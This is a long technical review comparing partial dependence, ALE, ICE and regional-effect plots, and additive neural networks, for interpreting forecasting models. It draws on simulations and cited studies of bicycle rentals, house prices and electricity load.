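The comparison with M plots goes too far, because an M plot can slope steeply for an input that the model ignores, whereas ALE absorbs only interactions that involve the plotted input. The appropriate value is 0.14 for someone who wants to know how the model responds to $x_2$ near 60 under the conditions that usually accompany it, and 0.5 for someone who wants one description of the formula regardless of the data.

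So far the model has been correct everywhere. For each correlation, Grömping then fits two random forests, each an average of 1,000 decision trees, to 2,000 simulated observations. The forests differ in how many inputs the trees may choose from at each split. At a correlation of −0.9, their mean squared errors on a grid that also covers the empty corners are 336 and 133, compared with 0.04 for the correct linear model. The training data could not have shown which forest was worse, because both account for 95.3 percent of the variance there, compared with 96.2 percent for the linear model.

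For the worse forest, the PD curve is almost flat, although the true slope is 0.5. Each observation's prediction rises with $x_2$ near its own data point and falls elsewhere, and the falling stretches mask the rising ones in the average. The ALE curve adds up the rising pieces and has roughly the correct slope in the middle of the range. Grömping is still not confident that ALE always estimates something reasonable, but concedes that PD has a "severe extrapolation problem" with flexible models and correlated inputs, a problem that neural networks share with the forests. Although Grömping's algebra favours PD, the simulation closest to a forecaster's situation favours ALE.

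The choice made less difference in Grömping's real example, the fuel economy of 392 cars. Engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90, and a random forest and a hand-built linear model each explain about 88 percent of the variance. The PD and ALE curves are fairly similar for displacement, weight and model year in both models. They differ clearly only for horsepower in the linear model, probably because that model's interaction terms produce extreme predictions for combinations such as high horsepower with a small engine.

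Grömping calls ALE plots "defective" and recommends PD plots with two additions. One is a curve for each observation, with a point marking its actual prediction, to show how far the curve extends from the data. The other, for strongly correlated inputs, is a stratified PD plot. The analyst divides the observations into groups by the correlated input, computes a PD curve for each group, and draws it only over the values that occur in that group. When Grömping divides cars into five groups by horsepower, fuel economy falls steeply with displacement in the least powerful group and hardly at all in the most powerful. Dividing by horsepower also partly separates the cars by weight and number of cylinders. In a network with 24 hourly lags, dividing by one lag would likewise partly separate the observations by neighbouring lags.

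Recent guides only partly agree. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) also suggests adding individual curves or stratifying by a second input, but advises against PD altogether when inputs are highly correlated. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends PD for independent inputs and presents ALE as the alternative for correlated ones. Stratification also brings PD closer to ALE, because it reduces extrapolation by comparing observations only over values that occur among similar observations, much as an ALE bin does.

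### From the model to the world

PD has another attraction for people who want to act on a forecast. Zhao and Hastie (2021), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that Friedman's formula is the same as one that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causality, published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data. Pearl's back-door adjustment formula, written for averages, is

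$$E[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int E[Y \mid X_1 = x_1, X_2 = x_2]\; p(x_2)\, dx_2$$

Here $Y$ is the real outcome, and $do(X_1 = x_1)$ means that someone sets the input to $x_1$ rather than just observing that value. A good forecasting model approximates the average outcome for each combination of inputs, which is the expectation inside the integral. Replacing that expectation with $f(x_1, x_2)$ gives the PD curve. The curve then estimates how the real outcome would respond to an intervention, which is a much stronger claim than one about the model alone.

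The claim holds only if the other inputs satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion, which uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. None of the other inputs may be something that the plotted input influences, directly or indirectly. They must also block every back-door path, which is a chain of arrows, pointing in any direction, that connects the plotted input to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the plotted input. Roughly, each such path corresponds to a common cause. Adding more inputs is not always safe, because adjusting for a variable that two others both influence can open a blocked path.

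Zhao and Hastie also require a model that predicts well. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, a discussion of Apley and Zhu's paper, adds two standard assumptions of causal inference, consistency and overlap. Forecasting models are in a poor position to meet the full list:

| Condition | What it requires | Prospects in forecasting |
|---|---|---|
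| Accurate model | $f$ is close to the true average outcome for each combination of inputs | Good where data are dense |
| No descendants | The plotted input influences none of the other inputs | Poor for older lags, and for the month or hour when weather is also an input |
| Blocked back-door paths | The other inputs account for all common causes | Fair for some weather inputs, poor for most economic ones |
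| Consistency | Setting a value has the same effect as that value arising naturally, and one observation's value does not affect another's outcome | Doubtful in time series, where effects carry over |
| Overlap | Every value of the plotted input can occur with every combination of the others | Poor when inputs are strongly correlated |

Lagged inputs often break the rule about descendants. If Monday's demand influences Tuesday's, a PD curve for Monday's demand omits any effect that passes through Tuesday's, because it holds Tuesday's fixed. Only the most recent value of a series has no later value in the model to influence. The best candidate is perhaps the current temperature in a model whose other inputs are the month, the hour and a holiday marker. Temperature changes none of these, and they account for much of what it shares with demand. Even there, overlap fails because July temperatures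 don't occur in January. A typical network with dozens of lags will meet the conditions for few of its inputs, if any. Zhao and Hastie call the criterion "a fairly strong requirement" and note that people who collect data for prediction usually neglect to check it.

The causal argument depends on overlap, which, as Zhao notes, is closely related to extrapolation, the problem ALE is meant to avoid. If there are no hot January days, demand on such a day cannot be estimated from the data, yet both the causal formula and the PD average require that number. Correlation strong enough to make a PD plot unreliable therefore also undermines its causal reading.

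In *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, Dassen tested the argument with random forests on data simulated from five causal diagrams, each with two inputs. When the back-door criterion held, the PD curves matched the true effect of an intervention fairly well, except at the extremes of the input's range. In one diagram that violated the criterion, the plotted input affected the outcome only through the other input. For that diagram, the PD curves were much too shallow, and they sloped the wrong way in four of the nine combinations of sample size and noise.

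Zhao and Hastie's examples with real data need assumptions that only knowledge of the subject can support. They plot house prices in 506 areas around Boston against the concentration of nitrogen oxides, assuming that pollution influences none of the other inputs. In the plots from three kinds of model, prices hardly change until pollution reaches a fairly high level, and then they drop. They leave open whether pollution or something unmeasured causes the drop. When they plot cars' fuel economy against acceleration, even the direction of the effect differs among the three models. They recommend using PD plots to generate causal hypotheses for a more carefully designed study to verify.

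Most of these conditions are unnecessary if the question is only about the model. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024) prove in *Causal Dependence Plots* that a PD plot with its individual curves shows the natural direct effect of an input on the model's prediction, which is the effect of changing that input while every input it influences stays at its recorded value. The result holds whatever the causal relations among the inputs, but it does not extend to effects on the real outcome.

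In a simulation by Loftus and colleagues, parents' income raises school funding, funding raises graduates' salaries, and income lowers salaries slightly when funding is held fixed. A random forest trained on these data had a rising PD curve for income. The curve described the forest correctly but had the wrong sign for income's direct effect on salaries. ALE has its own causal interpretation, which rests on different assumptions about how the inputs influence each other.

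### Predictions for unusual conditions

The argument about extrapolation can also count in favour of PD, because forecasters sometimes have to use a model on combinations that were rare or absent in training. A bank might run a scenario in which interest rates rise sharply while unemployment stays low, or a pandemic might break the usual link between electricity demand and the working calendar. In the earlier rental example, two networks that fitted the data equally well differed by 1,000 rentals on hot January days. Someone who expects warmer winters has good reason to want a method that shows this difference. A PD curve will show it because it includes the predictions for hot January days, which an ALE curve leaves out if its bins are narrow enough to stay near the data.

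But a PD curve is an imprecise tool for this purpose. In that example the difference moved the average by 500, because half the rows were January days. With data from the whole year, January would supply about a twelfth of the rows and the average would move by only about 83. Errors in opposite directions could also cancel. And the average gives the plausible warm January the same weight as combinations that will never occur, such as a freezing day in July. Someone with a particular scenario in mind will learn more by running the model on that scenario.

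Grömping's more flexible solution is to draw the plot from data other than the training data. The analyst should ask which combinations of feature values will occur when the model is used, and for which of them its predictions are valid. If some of those predictions are invalid, no choice of plot can fix them. ALE users can likewise compute their curves on data from the new conditions, if they have such data or can simulate it.

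### Which question the reader is asking

PD and ALE average the same local effects over different observations, so their curves have the same shape if the inputs are independent or if the local effect of the plotted input does not depend on the others. Grömping uses the independence case to save time with slow models. Shuffling the plotted input's column breaks its correlation with the other inputs, so an ALE curve computed from the shuffled data approximates the PD curve in a fraction of the computing time.

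A bank would use a PD curve to find out what its model would forecast, on average, with the interest rate set to 8 percent in every recorded month. If a grid operator wants to know how much a one-degree temperature error matters on hot days, given the other conditions usual on such days, the ALE curve is the right one. Apley and Zhu would warn the bank that a flexible model's average forecast may be worthless if rates of 8 percent never occurred alongside most of those months' other conditions. Grömping would agree that the bank should use such predictions with great care or not at all, but would still draw the PD curve, because an ALE curve would not show what the bank wants to know.

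## The case that one average curve is not enough

The bank's PD curve and the grid operator's ALE curve average over different observations, but each reduces the model's response to a single line. Some researchers object to using a single line at all, because an input's local effect varies between observations when the input interacts with others. They call this variation heterogeneity, and they point out that an average can hide an effect the model has or show a pattern that no observation follows.

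### Effects that cancel

Suppose a network forecasts daily train passengers. An extra hour of sunshine adds 500 passengers to the forecast on days off, when people travel to the coast, and removes 500 on working days, when commuters cycle instead. If the data contain equal numbers of both kinds of day at every level of sunshine, the average local effect in each bin is (500 − 500) / 2 = 0. The ALE and PD curves are then both flat, although sunshine changes every forecast. With the usual five working days to two days off, both curves would fall by about 214 passengers per hour of sunshine, which doesn't match the effect on either kind of day.

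Correlation and extrapolation play no part here, so switching from PD to ALE does not help. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, constructed a simulated case that later papers reuse:

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0) + \text{noise}$$

The inputs are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0)$ is 1 when $X_3$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so the slope for $X_2$ is 5 in half the data and −5 in the other half. Goldstein and colleagues fitted boosted trees to 1,000 observations. In the PD plot, $X_2$ appeared hardly to matter, even though the relationship was obvious in a scatterplot of the raw data.

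They found the same thing in a clinical trial with 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. Their model's average curve was flat, as if the choice of treatment made no difference. But for individual patients, the predicted difference ranged from −3 to +3 points on a depression scale, almost a fifth of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better outcomes with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

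### A curve that no observation follows

Averaging can also create a pattern. Take the product $f = x_1 x_2$ again, this time with standard normal inputs, which have mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of $r$. The PD curve for $x_1$ is $x_1 E[X_2] = 0$. For the ALE curve, the local effect of $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the average of $x_2$ among observations with $x_1 = z$ is $rz$. Adding up these averages and centring the result gives

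$$ALE_1(x_1) = \int^{x_1} r z\,dz - \text{constant} = \frac{r}{2}\,(x_1^2 - 1)$$

With $r = 0.9$, the curve's height is −0.45 at $x_1 = 0$ and 1.35 at $x_1 = \pm 2$.

As in the earlier example with six observations, each observation's prediction is a straight line in $x_1$ with slope $x_2$, so none has the U shape of the ALE curve. The curve falls where $x_1$ is negative because most observations there also have negative $x_2$, and it rises where $x_1$ is positive because most observations there have positive $x_2$. For an observation with $x_2 = 1.8$, the prediction would rise from −3.6 to 3.6 as $x_1$ went from −2 to 2, yet the ALE curve has the same height at both ends.

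The U still describes the predictions reasonably well when $r$ is 0.9, because $x_2$ is then nearly equal to $x_1$ and the product is nearly $x_1^2$. The sum of the two ALE main effects accounts for 98 percent of the variance in the predictions, while the PD main effects account for none of it. At $r = 0.5$ the ALE share drops to 55 percent. So the ALE curves can summarise the model's predictions well for data like the training data and still be a poor guide to how either input affects the prediction when the other is held fixed.

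Apley and Zhu therefore warn against interpreting such main effects "in a vacuum". In their decomposition, the main effects leave out the second-order effect, $x_1x_2 - \frac{r}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$. At the point (2, 2), the average prediction of 0.9, two main effects of 1.35 each and an interaction of 0.4 add up to the correct value of 4. At (2, −2), the average and the main effects are the same, so someone who looked only at the main effects would expect the same prediction, but the interaction is −7.6 and the prediction is −4.

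### A curve for each observation

Goldstein and colleagues propose plotting the individual responses before averaging them. To draw an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, the analyst takes one row of the data, sets the input to each value on a grid while keeping the rest of the row fixed, and joins the resulting predictions. Repeating this for every row gives a set of curves whose average is the PD curve. If the input does not interact with the others, the curves are parallel. In the train example, half of the curves would rise and half would fall.

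Curves that start at very different heights are hard to compare. A centred ICE plot therefore subtracts from each curve its value at a reference point, usually the smallest or largest value of the input. A derivative ICE plot shows the slopes of the curves, with their standard deviation underneath, which helps locate the interaction. Colouring the curves by a second input can suggest why the curves differ, though the analyst has to guess which input to try.

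In one example, Goldstein and colleagues use a small neural network to predict tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The average curve rises steadily with pH, but many of the curves for wines with little alcohol fall at first and then turn upward. Each curve has a dot at the wine's actual pH, and there are no dots where these curves turn upward. The network is extrapolating there, probably from the pattern for stronger wines. ICE curves use the same artificial observations as the PD plot, so they don't prevent extrapolation, though the dots can reveal it.

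A flexible model can fit interactions to noise, so curves that cross do not prove that the inputs interact in the world. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test. They fit an additive model, use it to simulate 19 data sets without the interaction, refit the original kind of model to each, and hide the real plot among the 19 artificial ones. A viewer who picks out the real plot has evidence of an interaction at the 5 percent level. The real plot stood out for the depression trial. For the wine network it was easy to confuse with another, so the evidence that the effect of pH really depends on the other inputs was modest. Even if the differences between curves come from noise, they matter to a forecaster who wants to know what the network will predict, because the network will apply them to new data.

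### The spread around an ALE curve

ALE has no direct counterpart to the ICE plot, because each observation contributes to only one bin. It does provide a set of local effects in every bin, and their spread can be plotted along with their average. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, developed this idea into a method they call robust and heterogeneity-aware ALE. They define heterogeneity at a value $z$ of the input as the standard deviation of the local effects there:

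$$\sigma^2(z) = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(z, X_2) - \mu(z)\right)^2 \Big|\, X_1 = z\right]$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average slope at $z$, the same quantity that ALE accumulates. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the network's slope with respect to the input at every observation, as in DALE.
2. Let an algorithm choose the bins, which may differ in width.
3. Average the slopes in each bin, multiply by the bin's width, and add up the results to get the curve.
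4. Compute the standard deviation of the slopes in each bin, and use it to draw a band around the curve. A second panel shows the full distribution of slopes in each bin.

For $X_2$ in Goldstein's simulated case, the curve is flat, but the band is wide and the slopes cluster at −5 and 5, so the reader can see that two opposite effects have cancelled out.

The choice of bins affects the spread more than the curve. Suppose an input enters the model only as $x^2$, with no interaction, and one bin runs from 0 to 1. The slopes in that bin range from 0 to 2 and have a standard deviation of 0.58, even though all observations follow the same curve. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that the variance of the slopes in a bin equals the true heterogeneity plus a term for how much the average slope changes across the bin. Narrower bins shrink this extra term but leave fewer observations for each estimate.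 The algorithm looks for the bin edges that minimise the sum of each bin's variance times its width, with a small discount for bins that hold many observations. By default, each bin must hold at least 5% of the data. This produces wide bins where the slope is steady and narrow ones where it changes.

Gkolemis and colleagues' main test compares RHALE's automatic bins with equal-width bins. The model is a piecewise linear function of $x_1$ plus the product $x_1x_2$, and the slope of the piecewise part changes from 2 to −2, 5, −10 and 0.5 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1. They computed reference values from a million simulated points and 1,000 bins, then drew 30 samples of 500 points each and estimated the average slope and the spread in every bin. RHALE had a lower mean absolute error on both measures than equal-width bins, however many were used. When a smooth function replaced the piecewise one,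 RHALE came close to the accuracy of the best fixed number of bins.

A repeat of the comparison used a neural network that predicts Californian house prices, with samples of 1,000 from 15,639 training observations. The errors were again close to those of the best fixed number of bins. This is useful because an analyst does not know that number in advance, but the gain is smaller than the piecewise example suggests. The error score for slopes also understates the error from wide bins, because it compares each estimate with the true average over the same bin and ignores any detail lost inside it.

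Another of their experiments compares RHALE with ICE plots for two nearly identical inputs. The model depends on the sum $x_1 + x_2$, and its prediction rises until the sum reaches 0.5, then falls. Gkolemis and colleagues define the correct effect of $x_1$ along the line where the two inputs are equal, and set its heterogeneity to zero. RHALE recovers this effect and the ICE curves do not. But the value of $x_1$ at which the prediction stops rising depends on $x_2$, and the ICE curves show that dependence correctly. They fail the test because this definition covers only the model's behaviour near the data, and defenders of PD and ALE disagree about whether an explanation should be limited in that way.

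A curve can mislead even when its band is narrow. In the product of correlated inputs, the standard deviation of the local effects is $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, or 0.44 when $r$ is 0.9, while the average slope at $x_1 = 2$ is 1.8. The band would look narrow around a U-shaped curve, even though no single observation's prediction follows a U as $x_1$ changes. RHALE measures how much local effects vary among observations with similar values of the input, but the opposite slopes in this example belong to observations at opposite ends of the axis.

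Slopes can also miss a sudden jump. For $X_3$ in the simulated case, Gkolemis and colleagues find no spread and wrongly conclude that the input is unrelated to the output. Moving $X_3$ across zero changes the prediction by $10X_2$, which can be anything from −10 to 10. Goldstein and colleagues had already shown this in a derivative ICE plot, where the interaction appears only between about −0.025 and 0.025. Only two or three of the 100 observations in the RHALE example would be expected to fall in that range, and the slope is zero everywhere else. Ordinary ALE differences across a bin containing zero would have picked up the jump.

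### Splitting the data until effects agree

A wide band shows that the effect differs between observations, but not which input is responsible. Regional methods search for that input, divide the data into groups in which the effect is similar, and draw one curve per group.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, do this with centred ICE curves. Their algorithm tries every other input and every possible split point. For each candidate split, it measures how far the curves in the two resulting groups lie from their own group's average, and it keeps the split that makes the total squared distance smallest. It then splits each group again in the same way, until further splits bring too little improvement. Their example is

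$$f = 0.2x_1 - 8x_2 + 8x_2\,\mathbb{1}(x_1 > 0) + 16x_2\,\mathbb{1}(x_3 = 0)$$

where $x_3$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The formula gives $x_2$ four different slopes:

| | $x_1 \le 0$ | $x_1 > 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3 = 0$ | 8 | 16 |
| $x_3 = 1$ | −8 | 0 |

The slopes average 4, but none of the four groups has that slope. Herbinger and colleagues fitted a random forest to 500 simulated observations and applied the algorithm to the curves for $x_2$. The first split, on $x_3$, removed 83.5 percent of the heterogeneity. Splitting both resulting groups on $x_1$ brought the total to 97.5 percent.

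REPID handles one input at a time, so each input can get its own set of groups. It also relies on ICE curves and therefore on extrapolation. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, which addresses both limits. GADGET can look for one set of groups that suits several inputs together, and it accepts other kinds of local effect, including the ones ALE uses. For ALE, it minimises the variance of the local effects within each bin.

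One test of GADGET used a neural network with ten hidden nodes, trained on 500 observations of an outcome that rises by 3 per unit of $x_1$ when $x_3$ is positive and falls by 3 otherwise. The average curve for $x_1$ was nearly horizontal. With ICE curves as the local effects, GADGET split the data at $x_3 = -0.003$, very close to the true boundary at 0, which removed 98.6 percent of the heterogeneity for $x_1$.

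When $x_1$ and $x_3$ were strongly correlated, the ICE curves extended into regions without data, but the ALE version still split on the correct input at roughly the correct point. This variant resembles the product example because low values of $x_1$ now mostly come with a slope of −3 and high values with a slope of 3, so a single ALE curve for the true function is roughly V-shaped. Splitting on $x_3$ gives two straight lines, one for each slope.

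The strongest evidence from a forecasting network comes from the bicycle data. Apley and Zhu's ALE curve for the hour of the day has peaks at about 8 am and between 5 and 6 pm. Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, a software package for regional effects, trained a larger network on the same rental records and found that this pattern belongs to working days. On days off, their network predicts a single, broader peak. They measured how much of the variance in the network's predictions a reader could reproduce from the plots alone:

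| Plots | Share of variance reproduced |
|---|---|
| One average curve for each of the 11 inputs | 70.3% |
| The same, with separate curves by region for hour and temperature | 90.2% |

Nearly all the improvement came from splitting the curve for the hour. Individual responses to the hour typically differed from the average curve by 96 rentals, which is not much less than the average curve's own typical variation over the day, 122 rentals. Separating working days from days off, then splitting working days by year and days off by temperature, reduced the 96 to 55. These figures use PD curves, so some of the differences between individual responses may come from unrealistic combinations of inputs. The package can run the same analysis with ALE or RHALE.

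Regional methods work best when an effect switches abruptly between a few conditions. If it changes gradually, a tree has to approximate the change in steps. For $f = x_1x_2$ with $x_2$ spread evenly between −1 and 1 and independent of $x_1$, splitting at zero removes 75 percent of the variance in the slopes, and using four groups removes 94 percent. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that deep trees produce more regions than people can easily interpret. Small changes in the data can also change a tree's splits. This is a particular problem in forecasting because neighbouring lags are often similar. With 24 hourly lags as inputs, several neighbouring lags would divide the data almost equally well, so the selection of one over the others does not mean much.

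### What plots of pairs can show

Defenders of ALE can reply that a main effect is an average by definition, and that interactions belong in second-order plots. Apley and Zhu make a similar point when they compare ICE plots to interaction plots rather than to main-effect plots. Their second-order plot for the hour and the weather shows how much the main effects leave out. The interaction ranges from about −50 to +60 rentals, which is almost as wide as the range of the weather's main effect. In the train example, a plot of sunshine against type of day would show both of the opposite effects.

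The difficulty is the number of plots. With $d$ inputs there are $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, so a network with 24 lags has 276, five times as many as the bicycle network. The analyst can plot only the pairs with the largest interactions, but the effect of one input may still be spread over its own curve and several surfaces. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a study in which 25 people used both separate curves for each region and heatmaps of pairs, and answered questions more accurately with the curves. The study was small, and the paper also proposes a model built from such curves.

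Plots of pairs also miss interactions among three or more inputs. If the model is $x_1x_2x_3$ and the inputs are independent with mean zero, every ALE main effect and second-order effect is zero, although each input affects nearly every prediction. Apley and Zhu do not expect analysts to use third-order plots, because these are hard to interpret and the effects are usually smaller. But in the larger bicycle network, the effect of the hour on working days differs between 2011 and 2012, so it involves three inputs. A regional method can draw this effect as two ordinary curves, one for each year, whereas a surface for hour and working day averages over the two years. Zhu and Apley's variance check would show that the plots miss something, but not which inputs are involved.

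## The case for forecasting models that can be read directly

Separate curves for subgroups and surfaces for pairs of inputs give an analyst more to look at, but they don't make the network easier to read. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when decisions have serious consequences, people should use models they can read, such as additive models, instead of trying to explain ones they can't.

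### Rudin's argument

Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched a model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time misdescribes it the other 10 percent, and a user who can't tell which cases are which has little reason to trust the explanation or the model.

Rudin argues that black boxes don't make up for this with greater accuracy, at least for data whose inputs have a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared on a fixed data set differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results led to larger gains, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. The most accurate models the team found used only a few meaningful inputs.

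### What ALE curves leave out

Rudin mostly has in mind explanations that are themselves models, built to imitate the black box. An analyst can turn ALE curves into such a model by adding them to the average prediction:

$$f_{ALE}(x) = E[f(X)] + \sum_{j=1}^{d} ALE_j(x_j)$$

If the original model is additive, this sum reproduces it exactly because of additive recovery. The curves are then the perfect explanation that Rudin's argument allows for. For any other model, the sum leaves out the interactions, and the curves don't show how much is missing. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal inputs, the models $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 + 5x_1x_2$ have identical ALE curves. These curves account for all of the variance in the first model's predictions but only 7 percent in the second's.

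Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, propose a number that fills this gap. Their interaction strength is the squared error of the summed curves, relative to the variance of the predictions:

$$IAS = \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - f_{ALE}(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar f\,\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average prediction. An additive model scores zero. Molnar and colleagues computed the measure for several kinds of model on four data sets, none of them with neural networks:

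| Data | Mean squared error, best additive model | Mean squared error, best other model | Interaction strength of the best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily bicycle rentals | 539,538 | 424,184 | 0.04 |
| Boston house prices | 17.7 | 13.2 | 0.10 |
| Superconductivity | 337.4 | 167.4 | 0.25 |
| Abalone | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.12 or 0.30 (two models tied) |

These results are hard to reconcile with Rudin's claim about accuracy, since the additive models had clearly larger errors on three of the four data sets. The ALE curves miss only 4 percent of the variance in the bicycle model's predictions, but that figure depends heavily on the data being daily totals. In the larger network for hourly rentals, average curves missed about 30 percent, mainly because the effect of the hour differs between working days and days off.

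Rudin also suggests that methods showing how predictions vary with the inputs be called "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. This description suits ALE well, and it weakens the argument somewhat, because a summary can omit things without being wrong. Readers may still mistake the summary for the whole model, but printing the interaction strength next to the curves would make that less likely.

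### How an additive neural network works

A readable model can still be a neural network. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) give each input its own small network and add up the outputs.

Every hidden node in Apley and Zhu's bicycle network mixes all eleven inputs. An additive version would have a separate subnetwork for each input. Each subnetwork turns its input into one number, and the forecast is the sum of these numbers and a constant. (For a probability, the model also passes the sum through a fixed S-shaped function.) To draw the curve for temperature, the analyst runs the temperature subnetwork over a range of temperatures, without choosing bins or averaging over other inputs. Agarwal and colleagues call the resulting graphs an "exact description" of how the model computes a prediction.

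The subnetworks have to be trained together. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) trained eight subnetworks separately on Californian house prices, then combined their outputs in a linear regression. The mean squared error was 0.499, against 0.388 for an additive network trained as a whole. A subnetwork trained alone learns the average outcome at each value of its input. M plots are based on this average, which includes the effects of correlated inputs, so combining the subnetworks counts those effects more than once.

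Forecasting models often have too many inputs for one curve each, so their designers assign a subnetwork to each group of inputs. The load forecaster in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) has one network for the last 15 days of demand and another for forecast temperatures, and adds terms for trend, season and special events. In *PatchDecomp*, Tomioka and Yoshimura (2026) divide the input series into short stretches and add up a contribution from each. The analyst can see what a group contributed to a given forecast, but cannot draw that contribution as a curve, because the inputs within the group can interact freely.

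### An additive network for French electricity

Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026), in *GraphToolbox*, a software package for forecasting with graph neural networks, include an additive model of the grouped kind. (A graph neural network passes information between connected places, in this case the 12 regions of mainland France.) They used it to forecast net load, the electricity demand that remains after subtracting wind and solar production, for every half-hour of 2019. The national forecast is a constant plus one contribution from each group, and the size of a group's role is the standard deviation of its contribution over the year:

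| Group of inputs | Standard deviation of contribution (GW) |
|---|---|
| Recent net load | 6.7 |
| Calendar | 4.0 |
| Other variables | 3.8 |
| Temperature | 3.4 |
| Cloud cover | 2.9 |
| Wind | 2.6 |

They also computed ALE curves for the same model, varying one value in one region at a time. No single wind value's effect had a standard deviation above 14 MW, less than a hundredth of the wind group's contribution. The model receives wind speeds for all 48 half-hours of the day in each region, so wind's effect is spread across hundreds of correlated inputs. An analyst who looked only at these curves could easily conclude that wind hardly matters.

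The readable additive model was also less accurate. Its root mean squared error was 1,833 MW, compared with 1,324 to 1,541 MW for ten unrestricted graph networks. The best of these was lucky, and its error averaged 1,441 MW over five further training runs, but the additive model's error is still 27 percent higher than that average. Some of the gap may come from interactions that the grouping rules out. For example, thick cloud at 6 pm removes solar power in June but not in December, and a model with separate groups for cloud and calendar cannot represent this. Additivity is probably not the whole reason, though, because a conventional additive model for each region, built from smooth curves, reached 1,723 MW without using recent net load.

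Campagne and colleagues use their additive network only for interpretation. Rudin's objection applies to that use too, because the contributions in one model may not reflect how another, more accurate model works.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Other recent forecasting comparisons are kinder to readable models. Brusaferri, Ramin and Ballarino (2025), in *From Distributional to Quantile Neural Basis Models*, compared additive and unrestricted networks on next-day electricity prices from October 2023 to September 2024. Their additive networks build every input's curve from a shared set of basic shapes, which keeps the number of weights manageable. One pair of models describes the price distribution with a formula, and the other predicts its percentiles directly. The mean absolute errors were:

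| Market | Type of model | Additive network | Unrestricted network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Formula | 10.23 | 10.50 | −2.6% |
| Germany | Percentiles | 10.41 | 10.63 | −2.1% |
| Belgium | Formula | 12.76 | 13.43 | −5.0% |
| Belgium | Percentiles | 12.83 | 13.43 | −4.5% |

The additive network performed best in every comparison. In the percentile models for Germany, its uncertainty estimates were also better calibrated. Its 50 percent intervals contained 52 percent of actual prices, while those of the unrestricted network contained 41 percent. Brusaferri and colleagues suspect that the unrestricted network overfitted.

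In Campagne and colleagues' tests on ordinary demand, the graph networks' advantage over additive models depended on how often the models were updated. When each model was fitted only once, the best additive model, which includes one interaction between temperature and the weekend, had an error of 1,062 MW, compared with 881 MW for the best graph network. When both were updated daily, the errors were 751 and 752 MW, respectively. Averaging five updated graph networks reduced the error to 678 MW, so the opaque approach kept some advantage for forecasters willing to run five networks.

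*Interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold Network with Feature-Isolated Temporal Attention Mechanism for Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) introduces LoadKAN, a demand forecaster. In the New York market, its average percentage error was within 0.17 points of the best opaque model's 3.17 percent. LoadKAN keeps its inputs separate in one stage of the network, which does not by itself make the whole model additive, so this result is evidence about designs that are readable in a looser sense. The gap can also be small when the readable model is not a neural network. In *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026), the best network ensemble had a squared error only about 2 percent below that of a simple regression.

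The broadest evidence comes from *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), which collected results for 430 data sets from 143 papers and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Networks did better on larger data sets and those with more inputs, but this advantage narrowed over time. Most of the networks were tiny, however. Of those with a reported depth, 70 percent had a single hidden layer, and the median data set had 1,400 observations and seven inputs. The review therefore provides little evidence about a forecaster with hundreds of lags and weather values.

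Di Cecco's experiments help explain why the cost varies so much. The method adds a penalty for interactions while an ordinary network trains. It takes two rows of data, $x$ and $\tilde x$, swaps their values of input $i$, and compares four predictions:

$$Q_i = f(x_i, x_{\setminus i}) - f(\tilde x_i, x_{\setminus i}) - f(x_i, \tilde x_{\setminus i}) + f(\tilde x_i, \tilde x_{\setminus i})$$

The penalty on interactions is zero for an additive model, for the same reason that a second-order ALE effect is. On the California house price data, a weak penalty removed 91 percent of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of the interaction raised the error to 0.470. On a small wine data set, a moderate penalty made the network more accurate in all ten training runs, which suggests that many of the unpenalized network's interactions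 were fitted to noise.

The 91 percent figure probably makes additivity look better than it is. Swapping values between random rows creates the same unrealistic combinations as a PD plot, such as a house with the latitude of San Diego and the longitude of San Francisco. Some of the interaction that the penalty removed may have existed only at such combinations, where it never affected a real prediction.

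### Tasks that reward interactions

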